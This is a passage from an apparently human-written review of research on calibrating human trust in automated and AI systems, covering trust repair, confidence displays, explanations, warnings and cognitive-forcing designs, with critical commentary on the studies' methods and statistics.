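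People can also perform well with a system they distrust. Lee and Moray found that a temporary fault lowered both trust and performance, which then recovered quickly, while a permanent fault lowered only trust. They suggest that operators learned to compensate for the permanent fault with their own skill, but had to work harder to do so. Good performance therefore may not show how much effort people spend supervising a bad system.

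The survey also reports differences between people. In an experiment by Kraus and others, participants who enjoy thinking hard used reliability information more. Pop and others found that people with high expectations of automation adjusted their trust better than others when reliability rose, but not when it fell. One study found that experts were less willing than lay users to rely on automation, which is a reason to be cautious about results from students.

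### When reliability changes

In one experiment in the survey, participants whose aid fell from perfect to 80% reliability rated it less reliable than did participants whose aid was 80% reliable throughout. When reliability rose, ratings rose by less than reliability did. Wischnewski and colleagues conclude that a fall in reliability reduces trust more than a rise restores it, and suggest that training might help people adjust to both.

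Part of this asymmetry makes sense. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* suggests that people who trust a system expect its advice to be close to the truth, so one bad recommendation gives them reason to doubt it. People who distrust it expect its advice to vary widely, so one good recommendation doesn't surprise them. Suppose the driver can't tell whether her car is on a road where it steers correctly on 99% of kilometres or one where it does so on only 70%. A failure is 30 times as likely on the worse road, but a success is only 1.4 times as likely on the better one, so it would take about ten successes to outweigh one failure.

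That reasoning cannot explain why participants rated an aid that had fallen to 80% reliability below one that had always been 80% reliable. They should have rated it above 80% if they considered its whole record, or at 80% if they considered only its recent record. They seem to have judged it against its earlier perfect performance. Underestimating an aid that has improved is less clearly a mistake, because anyone who takes its earlier record into account will rate it too low for a while.

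Newer experiments have not always found this asymmetry. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, asked 80 people whether images made up of blue and orange squares in a 51 to 49 ratio contained more blue or more orange. An automated aid advised them after they gave a first answer. Over 300 images, the aid's reliability either rose in steps from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50%, and participants rated their trust every ten images. Average trust did not change measurably in either group. But when the aid disagreed with them, participants whose aid was improving came to switch to its answer more often than those whose aid was getting worse. In an earlier experiment by Rittenberg and others with the same range of reliability, trust fell in both groups, including the one whose aid was improving.

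The change in switching may not mean that participants noticed the change in reliability. When an aid is nearly perfect, it disagrees mainly with people's wrong answers, which they are probably less sure of. They could switch more often for that reason alone, without revising their opinion of the aid. Participants also got no feedback on which answers were correct, so they had little chance of learning how reliable the aid was.

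Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, added that feedback in a similar experiment, telling 80 participants the right answer after every image. People whose aid started out perfect trusted it more throughout than the other group trusted theirs, and neither group's trust changed measurably as reliability changed. The first group still had more trust in the last 50 images, after hundreds of corrections, when their aid was no better than a coin toss and the other group's was perfect.

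Sudden failures seem to have a clearer effect on trust than gradual changes. In the driving experiment in *How Can I Trust You?*, drivers trusted the automation less and watched the road more immediately after it failed. Both returned towards normal once it worked again, but trust recovered more slowly than it had fallen. We can be fairly confident that people react to failures they notice, but we have much less reason to expect them to notice a system slowly getting worse or better.

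### Displays, explanations and feedback

Attempts to improve users' calibration had mixed results. Displays of confidence, uncertainty or current reliability helped in several experiments but had no benefit in others, and they sometimes increased workload. Explanations also helped in some studies but not others. Wang and others found that they helped with unreliable systems but not with very reliable ones. Feedback after the task improved calibration in three studies, but Lu and Sarter found no effect.

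Users must also decide how far to trust any information meant to help them calibrate their trust. In one experiment, participants relied too much on unreliable uncertainty cues. In another, by Rechkemmer and others, participants who received false figures for a system's reliability soon disregarded them and relied on what they saw. The difference may lie in how easily people could check the information against results.

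Mixed results can arise by chance even when a method works equally well in every setting. Suppose a display improves calibration by 0.4 standard deviations, and researchers test it on two groups of 36 people, which is the survey's average laboratory sample split in half. They would get a statistically significant result only about 40% of the time, so ten such experiments would typically produce four significant results and six nonsignificant ones. Wischnewski and colleagues describe the results study by study and do not calculate an average effect, so readers cannot tell real variation from chance.

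### Apologies, promises and denials

The survey treats experiments on trust repair as a special case. In these experiments, a system tries to win back trust after a mistake. It might apologise, explain the mistake, promise to do better or deny that it was at fault. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) defines repair as an act intended "to enhance an individual's trust", without specifying the level at which trust should stop rising.

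Suppose our driver believes her car is 96% reliable on every road. It drifts in the snow, and her estimate for snowy roads falls to 75%, close to the true 70%. If the car apologises and her estimate returns to 96%, the apology has repaired her trust but made her calibration worse. An apology would improve her calibration only if she had overreacted, for example by giving up on the car after one rare failure on a clear road.

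An explanation can work better than an apology because it can change trust by different amounts in different conditions. If a car tells a driver that snow hid the lane markings, she has reason to stay wary in snow and keep trusting the car elsewhere. A promise makes a claim about future reliability, which the user can check. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports research in which trust fell more sharply after a robot broke a promise than after it had used simpler kinds of repair, and the extra loss may be justified.

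Experiments give conflicting results on which strategy works best. In the survey, Kohn and others found that apologies regained more trust than denials, and two other teams found no effect of apologies. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, count three earlier studies in which a robot's apology repaired trust and three in which it did not. In their own experiment, promises and explanations worked better than apologies. Denial can do worse than saying nothing, according to *WSM-Aware HRI*, and *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) found that it made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did.

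Esterwood and Robert later found that robots' attempts to repair trust had a very small benefit on average. They combined 22 studies, with 3,763 participants, that compared such attempts with no repair. Hindi (2025), in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, reports that apologies and explanations worked best, but that Esterwood considers the overall effect too small to matter in practice. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) gives a more favourable summary, describing explanations, apologies and promises as consistently the most effective strategies. That can be true even if none of them has much effect.

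Repair also seems to affect some beliefs more than others. In preliminary results that the survey cites, Esterwood and Robert found that repair made robots seem more benevolent and honest but generally did not change how capable they seemed. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) found that an apology improved people's feelings about a robot but only partly restored their belief in its reliability. This is roughly how people should respond, since an apology is no evidence that the robot will do better. But *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) found that explaining a failure as an error repaired perceptions of ability too. Whether that change was justified depends on how likely the error was to happen again.

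Someone who has watched a robot fail three times has good reason to trust it less, and a repair strategy that erased those failures from her judgment would be dangerous. Yet researchers often describe it as a failure when trust does not fully recover. The World Economic Forum (2023) reports such a result from a study in which no strategy fully restored trust after a robot had made three mistakes. Esterwood sensibly concludes that robots should master a task before trying to repair trust. Repair can then give people evidence about performance. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) cites research in which trust rose above its original level after a robot showed that it had actually improved.

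Most studies of trust repair cannot show whether repair calibrates trust, because they measure only whether trust recovers. Researchers could test this by comparing a system whose mistake was a fluke with one whose mistake was typical. If an apology raised trust equally in both, it would not be helping people tell which system was more reliable. Wischnewski and colleagues excluded studies of explanations that lacked such a comparison but included repair studies that lacked one, and the reason is not obvious.

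### How far to rely on the survey

Three people independently screened 12% of the papers left after the first cuts, and their decisions agreed well (a score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). One person then screened the rest and recorded what the chosen papers had found. The score measures agreement only on which papers to include, so a second reader might have summarised their results differently.

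The survey also compares trust only with what a system can do, leaving out Lee and See's other two grounds for trust, process and purpose. Wischnewski and colleagues acknowledge this and cite work by Tolmeijer and others in which people judged an automated decision-maker to be more capable but less moral. A user could reasonably trust two equally accurate systems differently if one served her interests and the other served its owner's.

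The survey is also dated. Its search ended eight days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it contains almost nothing on the conversational assistants that most people now think of as AI. However, *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) still cites its criticism that researchers' methods and measures vary so much that their results are hard to compare.

The closest check is *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023). The researchers found 1,697 articles published between 2012 and June 2022 and kept 65. Two researchers independently read the 169 articles left after initial screening and consulted a senior colleague when they disagreed. To be included, an article had to define appropriate trust or a related concept, explicitly or implicitly, and could be theoretical or experimental. About three quarters of the full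 texts they sought had no such definition.

Mehrotra and colleagues also found mixed results. In about half of their 65 papers, researchers tried to make systems more transparent, and most of these papers reported that this helped people trust the systems appropriately. One team released a lemon scent in a driving simulator when the car became less reliable, and lavender when it became more reliable. But better calibrated trust often did not lead to better decisions by the person and the system together. In an experiment by Buçinca and others, cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, yet people using the AI still did worse than the AI alone. Researchers looked for over-trust in 45% of the articles with a user study, but often overlooked under-trust. A method that lowers trust regardless of a system's reliability would look successful in a study that measured only over-trust.

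The two reviews draw on many of the same experiments, so they are not independent evidence. They also sometimes interpret the same experiment differently. Wischnewski and colleagues report that Christoforakos and others found no effect on trust from making a robot more human-like, but Mehrotra and colleagues cite Christoforakos and others as finding that more human-like systems seemed more trustworthy. Anyone relying on a single result from either review should read the original experiment.

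Later reviews are mostly narrower. Esterwood and Robert's covers only how robots repair trust, and Raees and Papangelis focus on how researchers measure appropriate reliance. No comparable review has yet combined the results of calibration methods into an average effect.

### Whether a human-like manner can warrant trust

Several experiments in the survey gave a system a more human appearance or way of speaking. De Visser and others compared advice from a person, an animated character and a computer as its reliability fell from 100% to 67%, 50% and finally 0%. People considered the more human-like advisers more trustworthy. The paper's title calls this benefit "trust resilience", but trust should fall when advice becomes worthless. Jensen and others found a weaker effect. People saw a more human-like system as more benevolent but did not rely on it differently.

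Wischnewski and colleagues call this kind of trust unwarranted, because a human-like manner does not make a system more reliable, and warn that designers could use such a manner to make a poor system look good. They also doubt that designers can always avoid inducing this trust, since people will respond to the appearance of any robot with a body. They leave open whether inducing it is ever acceptable.

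They then raise an objection to their own classification. On Jacovi and colleagues' account, trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness "to some contract" causes it. If the contract includes a human-like appearance, Wischnewski and colleagues reason, then trust that results from that appearance is warranted after all. (The causal definition remains in use: *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) applies it to calibrated and appropriate trust as well.)

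The objection works only for a narrow kind of trust. If a language school promises a tutor that converses like a person, the tutor's natural manner warrants students' trust that it will converse naturally, but not that its grammar is correct. Jacovi and colleagues' intervention test would distinguish these two kinds of trust, since engineers could make the tutor's grammar worse without changing its manner.

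A driver can trust her car the right amount for the wrong reason, such as admiring its dashboard, so Mehrotra and colleagues allow that unwarranted trust can be appropriate. By this standard, a friendly voice could improve calibration among people who under-trust a good system. Mehrotra and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's compliance matched an aid's reliability more closely as the aid became more human-like. The friendly voice is risky, though, because it would raise trust just as much if the system were bad.

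A system's human-like manner can justify trust in its answers if that manner varies with how reliable the answers are. Mehrotra and colleagues describe spoken statements about what a system can and cannot do as a more human counterpart to confidence scores. If a car's voice sounded hesitant only when snow kept its cameras from seeing the lane, the driver would have a good reason to take the wheel when she heard it hesitate. She could not detect the problem from a voice that never varied, or from a display fixed at 96%.

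## Experiments that show users the system's confidence or reasons

A doctor who sees only a suggested diagnosis has little to help her decide whether to accept it. Designers often add information such as the system's confidence, its reasons or a note about its weaknesses. To test an addition, researchers usually give one group the advice alone and another group the advice with the addition, then compare how well the two groups tell good advice from bad.

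### Confidence that changes from case to case

In 2006, McGuirl and Sarter tested a confidence display on pilots dealing with icing in flight. Some pilots saw confidence values that were updated as the situation changed, while others saw one value for the system's overall reliability. *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference* reports that the updated values led pilots to reconsider their decisions and make more accurate ones. Both groups had some information about the system's reliability, so the advantage probably came from knowing how reliable it was at that moment.

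According to Cancro and colleagues, the pilots' display showed how closely current conditions resembled the system's training data. They suggest showing this alongside a model's confidence, because a model can be very confident about cases unlike anything in its training data, where its confidence is worthless.

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had people predict incomes with help from an AI. The display showed the AI's confidence as the number of times in ten that it was right about similar cases. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues report that these participants were more willing to trust the AI when its confidence was above 80% and more sceptical when it was below 60%. This is what calibrated trust should look like, but the participants' final predictions did not become significantly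 more accurate.

### What the user has to know

A confidence display shows a user which of the system's answers are doubtful, but she can do better than the system only if she has better answers to replace them. In Zhang and colleagues' second experiment, people working alone were right 63% of the time and the AI was right 75% of the time. Suppose half the cases are easy and half are hard, and the display correctly shows 90% confidence for the easy ones and 60% for the hard ones. A user might follow the AI on the easy cases and use her own judgment on the hard ones.

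| Who decides | Right on 50 easy cases | Right on 50 hard cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| The user, with the same facts as the AI | 35 | 28 | 63 |
| The AI on easy cases, the user on hard ones | 45 | 28 | 73 |
| The same, if the user knows something the AI doesn't | 45 | 38 | 83 |

A user with perfectly calibrated trust can still do worse than if she had ignored the confidence display and always followed the AI's advice. This happens when she has only the same facts as the AI, because she then finds the same cases hard. If she also knows something the AI doesn't, such as what people earn in a particular town, the display becomes valuable because it shows her when to use that knowledge. *Combining Uncertainty Information With AI Recommendations Supports Calibration With Domain Knowledge* examines this combination by showing people pictures of plants and animals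 with the probability the model gave to each possible label. Someone who knows birds could use a near tie between two species as a cue to look at the beak.

Users may also have goals that the model doesn't account for. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol describe a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm approaching. An AI correctly tells her that the left path is shorter. She takes it, finds no trees to shelter her from the rain, slips and injures her head. Even a perfectly calibrated confidence of 99% would have applied only to the path's length, and she also needed to think about shelter, or about whether to turn back. Benk and Sokol argue that trust calibration suits problems with settled goals and options, which many real decisions lack. Experiments whose tasks have known correct answers therefore test confidence displays under favourable conditions.

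Users also have to interpret the display. *Evaluating the impact of uncertainty visualization on model reliance* (2024) compared two ways to show uncertainty in college admissions forecasts and found that ordinal displays, which rank levels of uncertainty, were more likely to calibrate how people used the model. Fregosi and colleagues chose the labels high, medium and low because some researchers treat 75% as high confidence and others treat it as medium.

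Another approach is to adjust the confidence scores to allow for how people misread them. Prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, holds that people give too little weight to high probabilities and too much to low ones. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports better decisions after adding a layer based on this theory to a calibrated model. If people treat 90% as if it were 80%, for example, a designer could show them a higher number. That number would mislead anyone who took it literally, and a company could use the same technique to persuade customers to rely on a poor product.

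### When the confidence is wrong

Users who see an AI's confidence must also decide how far to trust that display. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when the display is wrong. They asked 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People scored about 65% on these photographs without help, and the AI was right 70% of the time. The confidence it displayed averaged 70% for a third of the participants, 60% for another third and 80% for the rest. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then answered again. They practised on ten photographs and then did thirty more, without learning which answers were correct.

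Only 29% of participants with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one recognised that it was miscalibrated, fewer than the 33% expected from guessing among the questionnaire's three options (underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident). Most people thought the AI's confidence was about right. The calibrated AI raised participants' accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, the overconfident one by 7.2 and the underconfident one by 6.5. People accepted more wrong advice from the overconfident AI and rejected more correct advice from the underconfident one.

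Participants could hardly have spotted the error by themselves. Even with the correct answers, they would have needed well over a hundred photographs to distinguish, with reasonable certainty, an AI that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them the correct answers during practice. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. But people then trusted the AI's answers less, even though it was still right 70% of the time. It would have been more sensible to keep trusting its answers as before and add or subtract about ten points from each confidence figure. With the overconfident AI, people followed less wrong advice than participants in the first experiment but also rejected more right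 advice. Their accuracy rose by 8.0 points, not significantly more than the 7.2 in the first experiment. The underconfident AI raised accuracy by 7.0 points, which was no real improvement either.

The wording of the message could explain part of this. To illustrate overconfidence, it described an AI that claimed 90% confidence and was right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Someone who took the example literally would have corrected too much. But overcorrection can't explain the result for the underconfident AI, because it would have made people follow that AI more. People seem to have taken the poor confidence estimates as a sign that the system itself was bad. The design can't show whether the message or the practice feedback caused this, since everyone in the second experiment received both.

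Fregosi and colleagues report a larger effect of wrong confidence. They gave 184 people twenty logic puzzles and advice from a scripted AI that was right on half of them. Accuracy rose by 20 points when the confidence label fitted the advice (high for a right answer, low for a wrong one) and by only 2 points when it did not. Part of this difference follows from the design, because anyone who accepts "high" answers and rejects "low" ones will do better when the labels fit the advice. The experiment shows that people follow such labels, but it can't show what they would learn from a consistently bad display, because every participant saw a mix of good and bad labels.

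The two teams also define calibrated confidence differently. Li and colleagues required only that average confidence match the AI's accuracy, while Fregosi and colleagues required the label to fit each answer.

### How long the damage lasts

People who do notice bad confidence estimates may stay wary after the estimates improve. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. A simulated AI answered 60 questions and showed its confidence each time. Participants judged whether each answer was right, bet up to ten cents on their judgment and then learned the result. The questions had invented premises, so participants could rely only on the displayed confidence. Their bets therefore measured their trust in that confidence more than their trust in the answers.

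For one group, the AI's confidence was informative throughout. Another group saw ten normal questions, then five wrong answers given with high confidence, then 45 more normal questions. The first group bet about seven cents on average, and the second about five. The second group was also worse at judging whether the AI was right (78% correct, compared with 89%), and after the errors it earned 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 for the first group. Five right answers given with low confidence did less harm, and people who saw them earned 4.2 cents per question.

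Some of this caution was justified. In the normal rounds, every answer with confidence above 55% was right. But by the fifteenth question, someone who had seen the five confident errors would have seen roughly as many wrong answers as right ones above 55% confidence. By the end, about 29 of 34 such answers would have been right. Since a bet won or lost the same amount, participants who still bet less than the full ten cents on these answers were lowering their expected winnings.

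A single confident error had no clear effect on bets. Three errors lowered bets by 0.8 cents and five by 1.4 cents, but further errors did not lower them more. Mistrust also spread between topics. When the errors were only in mathematics or only in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that topic and by 0.53 cents on the other. Some spread is reasonable if the same flawed method produces the confidence figures for both topics.

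The game took under seven minutes on average, so the experiment shows that mistrust lasts for dozens of questions but not whether it lasts for weeks. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses might weaken the mistrust.

### Explanations and missed errors

Seeing a system's reasoning does not always help users notice its mistakes, even though it can expose errors that a confidence score would not. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked lay people to estimate apartment prices after seeing a model's prediction. Some participants used a clear model, which had only a few features and whose workings they could see. They did not follow its predictions significantly more closely than other participants followed theirs. In some of the experiments, transparency made people worse at detecting the model's serious mistakes,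 perhaps because studying the model took attention away from the apartment. This harm is not inevitable, since people with clear models corrected mistakes better in a later experiment than in the first two.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, explanations of individual income predictions had no noticeable effect on trust, and accuracy, if anything, fell. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations from a language model made people rely on an AI more, but the increase was largely on trials where the AI was wrong, and accuracy hardly changed. That pattern needs a planned test, because it comes from an exploratory analysis that separated right and wrong trials to find out why more reliance had not improved accuracy.

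Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an explanation from that of the answer it comes with. They gave 27 people visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one panel missing. Participants answered alone, then could revise their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after the AI's answer and was 49% after the explanation. Participants' confidence in their own answers hardly changed when they saw the AI's answer but rose when they saw the explanation, even though their accuracy did not. This design could underestimate the effect of explanations, because people who have already answered twice may be reluctant to change again.

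Cohen and colleagues compared explanations with stated probabilities. They divided 100 people into five groups of 20 and gave each person ten puzzles. One group worked without AI and got 25% right. The other four groups saw an AI's answers, six right and four wrong. One of these groups saw only the answers, while the other three also saw either a written explanation, a heat map of the parts of the image that influenced the AI, or the probability of each possible answer. All four groups scored between 53% and 61%, with no significant differences between them.

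The groups seemed to differ more in how often they found the right answer themselves when the AI was wrong. People shown written explanations did so 16.2% of the time (about 13 of 80 opportunities), and people shown probabilities did so 37.5% of the time (about 30 of 80). These rates did not differ significantly across the four groups (p = 0.055), so this is weak evidence that probabilities work better. The explanations and probabilities also came from different models, which could account for some of the gap.

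The probabilities contained information that participants failed to use. Cohen and colleagues calculated how people in that group would have done if they had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability was far enough ahead of the second, and otherwise kept their own. With this simple rule, they would have scored 69.5% instead of 60.5%. The researchers devised the rule after the experiment, so it might do less well with new puzzles.

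### When explanations help

Explanations clearly helped on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people ten questions each, again with an AI that got six of them right.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
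| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| A language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People shown the language model's explanations followed right answers more often and caught more wrong ones, so they did not simply trust the AI more. They were the only group to exceed the AI's 60% accuracy, although they still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

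The most likely reason for the difference between tasks is how much work it takes to check an explanation. An explanation can help users spot a mistake if checking it takes less work than solving the problem. An LSAT question comes with a short text, so if an explanation relies on the claim that all the managers voted, the reader can look back and see that only some did. To check a claim about the pattern in a grid of shapes, she has to examine the shapes herself, which is most of the work of solving the puzzle. With an income prediction, she may learn that the model gave a lot of weight to education, but she can't check whether this person's education led to a high income.

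This condition also fits research by Vasconcelos and others. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites that research as showing that explanations help more when they reveal where and why an AI might fail than when they describe its reasoning in general terms. A user who knows where to look has less to check. But Cohen and colleagues did not vary how much effort checking took, and their two tasks differed in other ways, including the model that wrote the explanations. The expert explanations also helped much less than the language model's on the same kind of question, and participants found them less clear, so an explanation that is easy to check in principle can still be too badly written to help.

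Even when people can check an explanation, its tone may affect them. In an online study of 68 people checking facts, *Seeing the reasoning* (2026) found that correct reasoning raised trust, which is what should happen if readers check it. But cues of certainty raised trust too. (A chatbot that states its uncertainty in its own words raises the same problem in conversation.)

Some explanations are meant to convey uncertainty about a model as a whole. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) showed 100 people visual explanations of two models, one of which the researchers had designed to be more uncertain. People trusted the more uncertain model less, by 0.6 points on the study's scale. They ranked the models correctly, but they could still have trusted both far too much, because the comparison measures only relative trust.

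### Stated limitations

Designers can also tell users about a system's weaknesses before they use it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, 418 people in the UK each judged an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. For every lesion, they saw a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the pixels that mattered most. Five groups received different introductions to the system. One group saw no examples, while three others saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. The fifth group saw both and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the AI's prediction.

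Learning about this weakness had a small and inconsistent effect. The researchers used six measures of the AI's performance to test how well people's trust in individual predictions matched it, and the fifth group differed from people who saw no examples on only three. The introductions made no difference to overall trust in the system once the researchers accounted for people's earlier attitudes to AI. Whether the examples showed confident or unconfident predictions made no difference either.

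The set of 15 lesions that a person happened to see seemed to matter far more than the introductions, explaining about 31% of the variation in how well trust in individual predictions was calibrated, compared with about 3%. The researchers conclude that people noticed differences in the quality of the predictions, but there is a simpler explanation. If everyone gave the AI a trust rating of 70% whatever they saw, people whose set contained 70% correct predictions would look perfectly calibrated and people whose set contained 90% would look 20 points off, even though nobody had noticed a difference in quality. The set of lesions explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, which supports this explanation. Participants never learned the correct diagnoses, which may also be why their calibration did not improve over the 15 cases.

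A warning had a clearer benefit in Bo, Wan and Anderson's *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which compared three ways of improving reliance on a language model's advice. Only a disclaimer about relying on the model improved appropriate reliance, and it did so on LSAT questions but not on the other task. A general disclaimer can only prompt users to check answers, not identify the wrong ones, so it should help most where users are able to check. Leaving the model's answer implicit made people better at relying on themselves in both tasks, but took them significantly more time. Other researchers show a warning only when a user's behaviour suggests that she is relying on the system too much or too little.

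### Relying on the cue instead of checking

A language model's long answer can be right in one sentence and wrong in the next, so some designers mark the doubtful parts. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) found that people preferred and trusted a design that coloured every phrase by how factual it was likely to be, and said it made answers easier to check. People could hold these opinions even if the colours were wrong. Bo and colleagues measured reliance and found that highlighting uncertain text had the least effect of their three methods and worsened people's impressions of the system. Ojewale and colleagues (2026) studied visual uncertainty cues in personal, legal, medical and scientific decisions, and their title, *More is not better*, suggests that additional cues don't necessarily improve calibration.

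A cue could also replace the checking it is meant to encourage. Suppose an answer contains 100 statements, ten of them false, and a careful reader who checks them all would catch seven of the false ones. A highlighter marks 15 statements, including six of the false ones. Only four of the 85 unmarked statements are false, so the reader has some reason to trust them more than the answer as a whole. But if she checks only the marked statements, she will miss at least four errors, compared with three if she had checked everything without the highlighter.

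## Experiments that prompt users when they rely too much or too little

An adaptive system intervenes only when a user seems to rely on it too much or too little. It may then warn her, slow her down or change its own behaviour. Confidence displays and explanations, by contrast, appear whether or not the user needs them.

### Inferring over-trust from choices

A system can't directly observe how reliable its user thinks it is, but it can record when she uses it. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) infer from this choice whether she thinks she or the system is more likely to do a task correctly. They call it over-trust when she leaves the task to the system although she is more likely to get it right by hand, and under-trust when she does it by hand although the system is more likely to get it right.

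These definitions ignore errors in a user's estimate of reliability that don't affect the user's choice. Suppose our driver steers correctly on 95% of snowy kilometres and her car on 70%, but she thinks the car steers correctly on 90%. She overestimates it by 20 points but still steers by hand, which is the right decision, so the method has nothing to correct.

The method can also mistake other reasons for relying on the AI for over-trust. If the driver correctly rates the car at 70% but wrongly rates herself at 60%, she will let the car steer because she underestimates herself. She might also let it steer because she is tired. Okamura and Yamada suggest allowing for such reasons by multiplying the user's own chance of success by a factor below one, but somebody would have to find the right factor for each situation.

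The system flags every choice that fits the definition of over-trust, but shows a warning cue only if it has flagged the current choice and at least one of the previous two. For example, suppose an operator inspects roads with a drone. She can check each picture herself, with about 80% accuracy, or leave it to the drone, which is right 90% of the time in clear weather and 50% in a storm. A storm begins after her sixth inspection.

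| Inspection | Weather | Her choice | Flag | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Clear | Drone | No | No |
| 7 | Storm | Drone | Yes | No |
| 8 | Storm | By hand | No | No |
| 9 | Storm | Drone | Yes | Yes, because of inspection 7 |
| 10 | Storm | By hand | No | No |
| 11 | Storm | By hand | No | No |
| 12 | Storm | Drone | Yes | No |
| 13 | Storm | Drone | Yes | Yes, because of inspection 12 |

Under this rule, an isolated lapse does not trigger a cue, but an operator who used the drone for every third inspection in the storm would also never see one.

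### Looking for potholes in a storm

Okamura and Yamada tested the method with a similar task in an online drone simulator. They recruited 194 people and analysed data from the 116 who completed at least 15 inspections in time. Most of the others had steered the drone off its route. The drone's reliability fell from 90% to 50% when a thunderstorm began after the sixth inspection. An on-screen indicator showed the drone's current reliability throughout, and the instructions gave 75% as the average success rate for inspecting by hand. Four groups received different cues when the system detected over-trust, and a fifth received none.

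| Cue | Inspected by hand, clear weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Correct in the storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

People without a cue hardly changed their behaviour, although they could see the storm and the indicator. The written message, "This choice might not be a good idea", worked best. Only the group that received it inspected by hand significantly more often in the storm than the group without a cue. The group with the message also became significantly better at telling roads with potholes from roads without them.

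The groups did not differ significantly in the share of correct inspections, but the gain from the written message is probably real. People who inspected by hand in the storm were right about 86% of the time. Combined with the drone's 50%, that figure would give about 58% correct answers without a cue and 73% with the message, close to the actual results.

It is less clear whether the timing of the cue mattered. No group saw the written message at every inspection, or at random, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the message's timing from that of its blunt wording. It also can't show whether participants lowered their estimate of the drone's reliability or just did as the message suggested, and it didn't test under-trust.

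A cue is useful only if it changes what the user does. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes a later method, Pred-RC, which decides whether to show a cue by comparing how likely the user is to rely on the system with and without it.

### Making people think before they accept advice

Cognitive forcing is meant to help users notice for themselves when advice is wrong. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forms. Some participants had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button.

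The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and, for each meal, had to remove the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. In 75% of cases, a simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove. For comparison, some participants worked without AI. Others saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, sometimes with a note when the AI was uncertain.

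When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who immediately saw its suggestion followed it 64% of the time. With cognitive forcing, they followed it 48% of the time. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%, still well below the 49% for people who answered the same questions without AI.

Cognitive forcing did not improve overall performance. People found the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that people did about five percentage points worse with cognitive forcing when the AI was right. They made better use of their own judgment when the AI was wrong, but rejecting good suggestions nearly cancelled that gain. Cognitive forcing could make results worse in a job where wrong advice is rarer or where following it does little harm.

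People also found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they trusted and liked least, though the average difference in liking was small (3.6 out of 5 with forcing and 3.8 without). Buçinca and colleagues warn that users may resist such designs.

Forcing seemed to help mainly people with a high "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy thinking hard. Only they clearly improved on the whole task, including the choice of replacement. The evidence for unequal benefits is weaker for the choice of ingredient alone. With forcing, people with a high need for cognition followed the AI's wrong choice 57% of the time, down from 77%. Among the other participants the rate fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. This difference in significance doesn't show that the effects differ, and both groups became significantly better at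 finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. People with a high need for cognition also liked the forcing designs less than the others did.

### Intervening when trust is very high or very low

Buçinca and colleagues proposed using cognitive forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. Srinivasan and Thomason tried something similar in *Adjust for Trust* (2025). In their experiments, lay people answered science questions and doctors diagnosed invented patients, 30 cases each. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

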